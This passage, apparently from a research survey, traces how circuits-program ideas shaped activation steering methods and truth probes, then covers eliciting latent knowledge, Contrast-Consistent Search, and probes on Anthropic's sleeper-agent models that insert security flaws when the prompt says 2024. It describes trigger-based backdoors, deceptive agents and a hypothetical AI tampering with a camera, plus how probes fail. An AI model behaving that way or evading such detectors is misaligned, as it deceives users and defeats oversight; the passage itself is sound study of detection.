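Both studies found rapid growth in the use of a field's name, but neither tracked its individual ideas. A paper that adds a vector to the residual stream won't appear in either count unless its authors also use the label. Naming habits also vary between conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban observe that ACL authors tend to label papers by task, while authors at ICML, a general machine learning conference, prefer to name the method, so the same work on a model's internals could get different keywords in the two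 places. Measuring the spread of "residual stream" would require searching full texts, since the term names a part of the network and few authors would put it in a title.

### Two communities and the dispute over reinvention

Saphra and Wiegreffe say much of the confusion about the label arose because two communities grew separately. Researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and ACL added a track for the subject in 2020.

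The mechanistic community formed outside these institutions. Many of its members came from other fields, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI alignment community argued against publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many of the language researchers didn't know the mechanistic community was growing.

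This history lowers any count of the program's early influence, because academic databases omit many of the works that would have cited it. It also exaggerates the later growth. When people who had been writing forum posts began to submit conference papers in 2023, they entered the counts for the first time, although some had been using the program's ideas for years. Conventional databases still don't index blogs, so *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system for research on the mechanisms inside models, adds them to its collection of papers. The paper also notes that researchers often use different terms for closely related mechanisms, so counting one phrase will miss some of the work on an idea.

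The label itself acquired four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe:

- In the narrow technical sense, it covers research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network turns an input into an output.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it covers whatever the mechanistic community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

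The boundaries of mechanistic interpretability had become awkward by 2022, when Nanda's guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the ROME paper, the technique's supposed source. Use of the label has grown partly because its meaning has broadened. In 2020, "mechanistic interpretability" referred to the circuits work for which Olah had coined the term. By 2024, it could also refer to a probing study whose authors had learned their methods from language research, with no influence from the circuits program.

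As mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences, established academics complained that they were reinventing old tools. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov called a paper on controlling language models through their representations important work, but said it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. That year Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2024, Tim Davidson made a similar complaint about the curved shapes that researchers were finding in activations. These were social media posts, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem was. Better evidence comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who point out that popular tutorials often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relied on them would have missed the earlier work.

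Citations give the program too much credit for originating ideas that it reinvented. For example, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define features as directions in activation space and cite the 2022 superposition paper, which appeared nearly a decade after the work on word vectors. The citation may still accurately show whose work they relied on, since they could well have learned the definition from the 2022 paper.

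A method from another field could measure how far the two communities ignored each other. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of methods for drawing conclusions from data tables, sorts 181 works by the label each uses for its task and collects the 999 citations among them. It then tests whether works mainly cite others with the same label. If two labels each cover half of the works and researchers ignore the labels when citing, about half of all citations should cross between them. A much lower share would suggest separate literatures. Repeating the test on interpretability papers for each year could also show whether the gap closed after 2023.

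Academics had practical reasons to adopt the mechanistic label. It attracted students, and charities had given millions of dollars in grants for the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many language researchers began using the term to signal that they were part of the conversation. A laboratory that relabeled its work on probes would raise counts of the term without changing its methods, so counts from later years overstate the program's influence.

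### Citing without using, and using without citing

Researchers sometimes cite a work out of custom, or to show that they belong to a field, when it made no difference to their own. These ceremonial citations inflate the count. A typical sign is a mention in a long list in the introduction, with no trace of the cited idea in the method. A framing suggests what to look for, so it is more likely than an algorithm to be cited as background even when it matters. The finding that researchers mostly cite leading interpretability papers as background is therefore only tentative evidence that many of these citations are ceremonial.

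The more completely a field absorbs an idea, the more citation counts understate its influence, because people stop citing the source. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." Mathematicians, for example, don't cite Leibniz when they write an integral sign.

Comparing citations with uses of a phrase can reveal incorporation, in which a term becomes so familiar that authors stop citing its source. Suppose 50 papers use "residual stream" in one year and 45 of them cite the 2021 framework. Four years later, 1,000 papers use the term and 300 cite the framework. The drop from 90% to 30% would be a sign of incorporation, though some of the later authors might cite a textbook or a survey instead.

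In a recent survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the residual stream is already part of the standard description of a transformer, but superposition still comes with a citation. The survey covers the parts of a language model that researchers can study or change. Its first definition of the residual stream calls it the primary communication channel and gives its equation, all without a citation. The table of notation lists it beside the embedding matrix and the attention weights. The same part of the survey credits the 2022 paper for superposition and Geva and colleagues for the key-value view of feed-forward layers.

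Zhang and colleagues cite the 2021 framework in an appendix, alongside five other works, when they describe the residual stream as a central channel. They then argue that the stream's additive structure justifies using sparse autoencoders, so they use the idea as a working hypothesis and not just as notation. A citation count would include one citation each for the 2021 and 2022 papers and miss these differences in how the papers are used.

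Teaching helps turn an idea into notation. The 2024 course notes by Loftus and colleagues are for a session meant to give students a common notation for the transformer, including the residual stream. The notes credit the 2021 framework but begin with a later primer by Javier Ferrando and others, chosen because it unifies the field's notation. A student who learns the notation there may later cite the primer instead of the 2021 paper. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues based their diagram of the residual stream on a figure from the primer. In each such case, the idea reaches another reader without adding to the 2021 paper's citation count.

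## What the first steering methods took from the circuits program

To steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, researchers need a place to add it and some reason to expect sensible text afterwards. The circuits program offered ideas that help with both. The residual stream is a natural place to add a vector, and if features are directions, a vector can strengthen one feature and leave most others alone. Four papers from 2022 and 2023 founded this line of work on language models. Their citations and their algorithms give rather different impressions of what they took from the program.

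### Vectors found by gradient descent

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a model already contains what it needs to write any given sentence. They worked with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and kept its weights fixed. For a target sentence with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, they added a random vector $z$ to the activations at a chosen layer and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise

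$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z) .$$

They then gave the model only $z$ and a start-of-sentence token, and generated text by always taking the most likely next token.

The researchers compared the output with the target using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Adding vectors at layer 6 or 7 gave scores above 99, even when the researchers added them only at the first token. Adding them at the embedding gave a score of 34, and adding them just before the unembedding gave 7.

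A vector of 768 numbers has plenty of room for a sentence, so near-perfect recovery is less impressive than it sounds. The group estimates that the vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while a 128-word sentence takes about 896 bytes as plain text. But the method recovered strings of random tokens less well than sentences from books, so the vectors must rely partly on what the model has learned about language.

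The group's experiment on sentiment is closer to later work than its vectors that each reproduce one sentence, which aren't features in any useful sense. The group found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the result to the vector for a new review. With a multiple of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Going from positive to negative worked less well. At 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste, and it became "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2. The method did about as well as several models that other researchers had built around a space of sentence vectors, but methods from machine translation did much better.

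Subramani and colleagues place their work in the literature on controlled text generation. They build mainly on text autoencoders, which compress a sentence into a vector and reconstruct it, and on plug-and-play language models, a 2019 method that uses a classifier's gradients to adjust activations as the model generates text. They cite nothing from the circuits program. They add their vectors to "hidden states", and their diagram of the method omits the residual connections "for clarity", which suggests they didn't think of those connections as the network's main channel. The grade for the residual stream is therefore "none visible".

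### Shifting single attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from a gap between what a model represents and what it writes. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, a probe that classified answers as true or false was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers the model gave. Their method tries to close this gap in three steps:

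1. Train a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head, with 5,918 pairs of questions and labelled answers. Many heads were no better than chance, but the best probe was 83.3% accurate on answers it had not seen.
2. Select the heads with the most accurate probes.
3. While the model writes, shift the output of each selected head along its "truthful" direction, and repeat this for every new token.

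In symbols, let $a_h$ be the result of head $h$ before its block of the output matrix, $Q_h$. The stream after the attention layer is then

$$x' = x + \sum_h Q_h\,(a_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h) ,$$

where $\theta_h$ is the truthful direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For heads the researchers did not select, $\theta_h$ is zero.

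On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the method raised truthfulness on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions came from labelled answers to the same benchmark, and the gains on three others were smaller. A model can also avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", so the group also scored how informative the answers were. They found that stronger shifts made the answers more truthful but less helpful.

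The paper cites the 2021 circuits framework where it describes the transformer. It says this description is there "to set notation and context", and it presents the heads as independently adding vectors to the residual stream. This form has a real advantage, because multiplying out the equation gives

$$x' = \Bigl(x + \sum_h Q_h\, a_h\Bigr) + \alpha \sum_h \sigma_h\, Q_h\, \theta_h .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the text, so the method adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer. This amounts to ordinary steering with a vector built from selected attention heads.

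But Li and colleagues could have run the same procedure without this picture. The original transformer paper stacks the heads' outputs into one long vector, and adding $\alpha\sigma_h\theta_h$ to the matching part of that vector gives exactly the same numbers. They also justify their focus on a few heads by the probe results, not by an argument about the stream. Michel, Levy and Neubig had already switched off individual heads in 2019, so the citation here is easy to overrate. The residual stream is therefore best graded as "notation", though another assessor might suspect that the additive picture led the group to probe heads one by one, and grade it as a working hypothesis.

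The group traces the idea of perturbing activations to plug-and-play methods. It takes its probes from older literature, and its aim of finding truth inside a model from Contrast-Consistent Search, a 2022 method that looks for a truth direction without labels. It mentions mechanistic interpretability as a neighbouring field, and says "we make no claims about mechanistically understanding" the effect of the intervention.

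The personal links are closer than this suggests. Four of the five authors had worked on the first Othello study, and one of them, Martin Wattenberg, had co-written both *Toy Models of Superposition* and the 2017 paper on concept activation vectors. His involvement connects the method to both traditions but doesn't show which one supplied the idea of a truthful direction.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

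The third method needs no training and no labels. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$ at one layer. They then run it on the user's prompt and replace the activations $h$ at that layer with

$$h + c\,(h_+ - h_-) ,$$

where the strength $c$ is typically between 3 and 15. The method pads the two prompts to the same length and keeps the activation at each position, so the "vector" is really a short sequence of vectors. After this addition, GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

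Adding the activations for "Love" alone worked less well, perhaps because this also adds whatever the "Love" and "Hate" prompts have in common. Suppose "Love" has the activation (3, 5) and "Hate" has (−1, 5), where the second coordinate represents something the prompts share, such as being a single word. Adding five times "Love" shifts the model's activations by (15, 25), mostly along the irrelevant coordinate. Adding five times the difference shifts them by (20, 0). White used the same logic for his blur vector in 2016.

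The clearest numbers come from a vector for weddings. The group added the vector at each layer in turn and had the model complete "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times per layer. At the best layer, over 90% of the completions contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without it. That layer was the sixth of 48, although the paper claims that middle layers generally work best. The same vector barely changed the model's answers on a large test of general knowledge. This is good evidence for one topic and one prompt, but other vectors failed, and the group didn't understand when a large $c$ would damage the model's abilities.

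Turner and colleagues name word-vector arithmetic and smile vectors as precedents, and credit Subramani's group and another team with pioneering this kind of control. Turner's group had already tried the technique on a convolutional network that moves through a maze, so their method didn't begin with transformers.

Word vectors alone don't explain the result, however. When the researchers added the difference between the token embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, it had at most a very small effect on how angry the text was. Adding the difference between the activations at that layer had a visible effect. The useful part of the vector therefore seems to come from the computation in the earlier layers, though the researchers judged this from samples of text.

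Turner's group describes Inference-Time Intervention as an independent development of a similar method. It appeared as a preprint in June 2023, a few weeks after the group had presented activation addition in a forum post. The two methods may well have been developed independently of each other, but neither was independent of the circuits program, since both papers cite the 2021 framework.

The paper focuses on the model's "residual streams" and, "following Elhage et al. 2021", describes each attention block as adding an independent vector. But its algorithm never separates the contributions of different components. It needs only the vector that enters one layer, which Subramani's group had called a hidden state, so the grade for the residual stream is again "notation".

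The paper uses the idea of features as directions to suggest why the method works. The group observes that adding values to roughly chosen memory locations would break most computer programs, and asks why transformers should be different. They hypothesize, "following Elhage et al. 2022", that networks represent features of the input as directions. They add that the direction for love and hate stays roughly the same across many inputs.

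In the May forum post, the group treated linear directions mainly as a conclusion supported by its results. It remarked that GPT-2 for some reason still worked when activations were combined in a way that training had never required. The August paper also treats success as evidence for linear directions, but presents the idea as a hypothesis, with a citation. This change makes it doubtful that the 2022 circuits paper prompted the experiment, although Turner and several co-authors worked in an alignment research programme where the circuits work was probably familiar.

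### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) grouped reading and steering under one name and applied them to honesty, morality, power-seeking and other concepts. To find a direction for honesty, they instructed a chat model to be honest or dishonest and gave it otherwise similar text. They recorded the activations, subtracted them in pairs and took the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. This "reading vector" $v$ measures honesty in a new activation $h$ through the dot product $v \cdot h$. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough to find it.

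The group offers several ways to change the model. The simplest is to add the reading vector. Another is to run each new input twice, with a prompt to answer truthfully and then untruthfully, and add the difference in activations, which they call a contrast vector. A third, LoRRA, trains a small set of extra weights to produce similar changes without the additional runs.

They tested these on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which counts an answer as correct if the model gives the true option the highest probability. These scores can't be compared with the Alpaca scores, which came from written answers.

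| Method | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama 2 Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points, from 35.9% to 54.0%, comes from the contrast vector. The method computes this vector afresh for every input, and using it takes over three times as much computation. A single fixed direction for honesty gained only 6.5 points on the same model. The larger gain is therefore weaker evidence for a stable honesty direction than it might seem.

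Another experiment supports the distinction between reading a feature and writing it. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, or how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, gave the most accurate classifier, but moving activations along its direction hardly changed the model's text. The difference between the two classes' average activations performed best across tests of classification, steering and removal.

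The researchers draw little on the circuits program when they describe their method. They write about "representations" and "neural activity", and do not rely on the residual stream as a channel. They still encounter one consequence of that channel, because a change at an early layer carries through to later ones and can weaken contrast vectors computed in advance. They therefore modify the earliest layer first and recompute the next vector after each change. One could have predicted some interaction of this kind from the additive picture, but they treat it as a practical matter. For the residual stream, the grade is "none visible".

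### The argument for working from the top down

Zou and colleagues trace their approach to cognitive neuroscience. They place mechanistic interpretability in the "Sherringtonian" view, in which cognition arises from connections between neurons in circuits, and their own work in the "Hopfieldian" view, in which it arises from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Their top-down approach starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for its representation, while the bottom-up approach of mechanistic interpretability starts with small mechanisms and tries to combine them into an explanation of the whole.

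Part of their case is that finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work. They also argue that complex systems have properties that are hard to see in their parts, and that changing a low-level mechanism can have diffuse and unexpected effects elsewhere. Engineers who want to make a complex system safe therefore often start with the system as a whole. In an appendix, the group writes that representation engineering "is not applied mechanistic interpretability", and compares the two fields to biology and chemistry. They accept that the fields overlap and want research in both.

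Their strongest claim is that circuits probably can't fully explain neural networks, even in principle. As evidence, they cite older work on residual networks as iterative refinement, the finding that these networks keep working after whole layers are removed, and similar results in language models. They call these findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

The evidence counts against the idea that every layer performs one indispensable step, but it is less of a problem for the circuits the program described. Elhage and colleagues built their framework on the same additive equation, in which a signal can bypass any layer. An induction head can depend on one earlier head even if most other layers are expendable. If several components can do the same job, a network may also keep working after losing one, which makes its circuits harder to find but doesn't show that it has none.

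The contrast between circuits and representations is also less sharp than the neuroscience suggests. Representation engineering shares the 2020 circuits essay's first claim, about features as directions, and sets aside its second, about circuits. But after finding a direction, a circuits researcher wants to know which components write it and which read it, while a top-down researcher can start using it straight away.

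A direction used without an explanation may track something other than the intended concept. The group's detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, perhaps because the phrase often occurs near immoral acts. They also report that a small set of examples sometimes yields a direction for some superficial property. White's smile vector also picked up gender. A circuit analysis might show what such a direction tracks, but nobody had one for concepts like honesty in a model with 13 billion parameters, where the top-down method gave measurable results.

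### Belinkov's complaint

In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov complained that *Representation Engineering* neglected earlier research. The published paper only partly supports his complaint. It cites work on word vectors, the gender direction, linear probes and concept activation vectors, as well as several papers on concept erasure, but most get no more than a sentence and some may have been added in a revision.

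The complaint is fairer when applied to the paper's account of its own history. Zou and colleagues write that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning", yet researchers had been studying concepts as patterns across many neurons for years. The closest precedent for their reading vector is the gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues computed in the same way from pairs of words in 2016. Zou and colleagues cite this work for finding bias in text, not for its method. They therefore give neuroscience more credit, and language research less, than the algorithm warrants.

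### Rewriting the methods without the borrowed ideas

The methods in all four papers would work without the cited idea of the residual stream, so the citations don't show that the methods depend on it. One can replace the term with "the hidden state entering layer 6", or with the stacked results of the heads, and every calculation stays the same. The architecture does need to tolerate an added vector, but that is a property of the network, and Subramani's group used it without the circuits program's description.

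Any method that applies a fixed vector to new text depends on the idea of features as directions, because the property must have roughly the same direction in the new text as in the examples used to estimate the vector. Suppose honesty moved activations one way for questions about history and an unrelated way for questions about medicine. A vector estimated from the history questions would then be useless for the medicine questions, and there would be no reason to average examples, fit one probe or reuse the difference between two prompts.

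| Paper | Residual stream as a channel | Features as directions |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | None visible | Essential for changing sentiment, but not for recovering sentences |
| Li and colleagues | Notation | Essential |
| Turner and colleagues | Notation | Essential |
| Zou and colleagues | None visible | Essential for reading vectors, but not for contrast vectors |

The exceptions in the last column are methods that compute a new vector for each sentence or input, so they would still work if the useful direction were different every time.

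The circuits program is only one of several likely sources for the idea of directions. Other likely sources were text autoencoders for Subramani's group, probes and Contrast-Consistent Search for Li's group, and word vectors, image generators and its own maze experiment for Turner's group. Of the four papers, only Turner's explicitly takes its hypothesis about directions from the program.

Turner and colleagues use that citation, which is to the 2022 paper on superposition, for the simpler premise that features are directions, so a citation count would overstate the influence of superposition itself. None of the four algorithms has a step that requires more features than dimensions. Superposition matters more for predicting side effects, since adding a vector for one feature can also shift the readings of other features whose directions overlap with it.

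A borrowed notation may still have helped in ways that the algorithms don't show, because someone who already thinks of a transformer as a running sum may find it more natural to try adding a vector. The earlier work by Subramani's group shows that researchers could come up with this idea without that picture, but it doesn't show that Turner's group did.

### Contrastive activation addition and the standard vocabulary

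The next step was to replace a single pair of prompts with many. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, collect $N$ pairs of examples that do and don't show a behaviour, such as factual and hallucinated answers, and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(h_+^{(i)} - h_-^{(i)}\bigr) .$$

The method adds a positive or negative multiple of $v$, a vector averaged over many pairs of prompts, at every token position after the user's prompt. Averaging helps because two prompts almost always differ in more than the intended behaviour. Suppose the behaviour shifts some coordinate by 1, and unrelated differences add random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A vector from one pair is then mostly noise on that coordinate, but averaging over 100 independent pairs reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.3. Averaging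 doesn't remove a difference that recurs in every pair, such as one set of answers always being longer.

The method combines activation addition with the older difference in means, and it depends on features being directions for the same reason its predecessors do. Two of its authors, Turner and Evan Hubinger, link it to both groups of researchers. Hubinger had worked on the follow-up to the superposition paper.

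Over time, the circuits program's vocabulary needed less explanation. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues put "residual streams" in quotation marks and cited the 2021 framework for the term. Rimsky and colleagues write of "residual stream activations" in their abstract without quotation marks. By 2026, a survey such as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* could define the stream without a citation. Some papers continued to trace the idea of directions to earlier research, including the 2026 work on steering with random projections, which traces it to word embeddings.

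## Directions in proposals for detecting deception and hidden goals

If features are directions, researchers can read a model's activations as well as change them by steering. Suppose a model represents "this statement is false" or "the coming answer will contain insecure code" as a direction. A linear probe could then detect it even when the model's text gives no sign of it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying. The agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to spot, yet still represent internally whether they are lying.

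A model can make a false statement because it is mistaken, so detecting false statements is not enough to detect lies. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) defines dishonesty as output that contradicts knowledge encoded in the model. Under this definition, detecting dishonesty requires comparing what the model writes with what it represents as true.

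### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the detection problem without assuming that models represent anything linearly. It appeared in December, the same month as the transformer framework by Elhage and colleagues. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

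Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that this would happen. The problem is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using what the predictor has inferred.

The obvious method, training the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, could produce either of two quite different reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. Their answers differ only when something happens that a person watching the footage would miss.

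A linear representation of the truth wouldn't solve this. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 if the diamond is safe and −1 if it isn't, and the second is +1 if the footage looks safe and −1 if it doesn't. In the training cases the coordinates always agree, so every activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and probes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) both classify them perfectly. For a convincing fake, the activation is (−1, 1), so the first probe classifies the diamond as gone and the second classifies it as safe.

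Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that failed for even one plausible kind of predictor. In their main test case, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers who search for a truth direction assume that, for at least some concepts, a weighted sum of activations is a good enough map. This assumption is much stronger than those in the 2021 problem statement, but researchers can test it on existing models.

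### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, starts with yes-or-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", it makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the answer word no longer separates the two groups.

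A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+,\, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the texts should be true. The second requires one of them to be close to 0. Each term alone has a useless solution, as the first two rows of this table show:

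| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss uses no correct answers, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy. They suggested identifying the "true" end by joining two statements from opposite sides with "and", because the combined statement has to be false.

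They tested six models on ten datasets. The averages below leave out one model whose training had included most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking, with the cutoff set so that both answers are equally common | 67.2% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

Compared with the better way of asking the model, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but fell from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. A direction found on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, which suggests that the method had not just learned a quirk of one task.

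In the experiment closest to lie detection, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, and the absurd answers did little to reduce the accuracy of most of the models. The unusual text may therefore have disrupted the affected model's answers, rather than leading it to imitate falsehoods while representing the truth internally. The researchers did not test a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up. They also note that the method works only if the model can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so as it processes the text.

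Contrast-Consistent Search depends on a direction that separates true from false, but the circuits program had little visible influence on it. The paper cites none of the program's papers and uses the term "hidden states" rather than "residual stream". The method uses neither superposition nor circuits. Burns and colleagues describe a variant that uses the first principal component as similar in spirit to the 2016 work on the gender direction. They do thank Jared Kaplan, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, for early suggestions and resources, and Christiano for discussions.

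### Other features that fit the loss

The method rests on the claim that few features besides truth behave consistently when a statement is negated. Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proved that the loss can't tell truth from any other yes-or-no property of the question. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the rest, and let a probe give

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h .$$

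The two probabilities add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0. The probe's output does not depend on whether cats are mammals. The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Which probe training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

To see what training finds, the group gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-Consistent Search and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) on the reviews. Many runs of Contrast-Consistent Search instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

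A probe trained on pairs of texts that make opposite claims can fit the loss without tracking truth. Let $s$ be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let $c$ be +1 if the text claims the review is positive and −1 if it claims the opposite. The claim is true when $sc = 1$. Let $w$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A probe for $w$ alone would give both texts in a pair the same value, which the loss penalises. But $wc$ changes sign between the two texts, as $sc$ does, so a probe for $wc$ fits the loss perfectly. Hänni and colleagues found that random layers make combinations of features linearly readable, which suggests that activations may often contain such products.

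Because "Banana" and "Shed" are artificial distractions, the group also tested opinions. When the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, this happened only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On those texts, almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search runs gave Alice's answer, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

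The group could not be sure that any probe had detected Alice's beliefs. Where the prompt stated her opinion, the probe might have detected only whether two words matched. Either way, it was not detecting the model's own assessment.

The special loss may also contribute less than the pairs of texts. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, taking the first principal component of the differences between paired activations gave 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for the full method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two approaches agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the weakness arises because the method subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

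Farquhar and colleagues draw on superposition to dispute Burns's suggestion that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them all and identify the model's own view. They cite *Toy Models of Superposition* for the point that language models can represent many features. Representing the beliefs of political groups, superstitious people and celebrities would help a model predict internet text, and all of these beliefs would be consistent under negation. They use superposition as a working hypothesis in their case against future unsupervised methods, but their proofs and experiments do not depend on it.

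### Probes on models with hidden triggers

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by building a model whose bad behaviour they understand. Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes an attempt to tell from activations when such a model is about to misbehave.

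The detector needed only two short texts, neither of which mentions code or the year. Each asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and used the difference as their direction. They then measured how far the activation extended along this direction at the end of each test prompt, before the model began its answer.

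The detector scored 99.3% on a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. Similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked with other base models, other ways of training the trigger, and a model that answered every question with "I hate you". But some much less sensible directions scored highly too:

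| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger | Up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Most random directions did poorly, and identifying the best ones requires labelled test prompts. Still, the table suggests that the two texts had not captured a precise concept of danger. On coding questions, the model's activations differed so much between the two years that many directions would pick up part of the difference. The first principal component of those activations seemed to represent this difference about 45% of the way through the network. The year made little difference on other questions, so the direction appears to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. The method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the trigger training.

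The researchers warned that the training used to insert the trigger might itself have made the difference so large. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such prominent direction. A forum post, *language models learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, cites a later paper's claim that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

A detector with a high AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. Among a million prompts, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A developer would need a much lower false alarm rate, or a second check that uses few resources.

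This work came from the company that now houses the circuits program, and the post uses the term "residual stream" throughout. But its method, a difference in means, needs a direction without requiring a theory of superposition or a search for the circuit that detects the year. The post traces probes to earlier research on image models, and closely related techniques to representation engineering. Ideas associated with superposition appear only in the plans for future work, where the researchers hope that learned dictionaries of features will give better classifiers.

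### Strategic deception, hidden objectives and personas

A fixed trigger is a simple form of hidden behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and others (2025) applied linear probes to strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone in pursuit of a goal. Their approach again depends on a direction staying much the same between the training examples and new situations. It does not require superposition or a known circuit.

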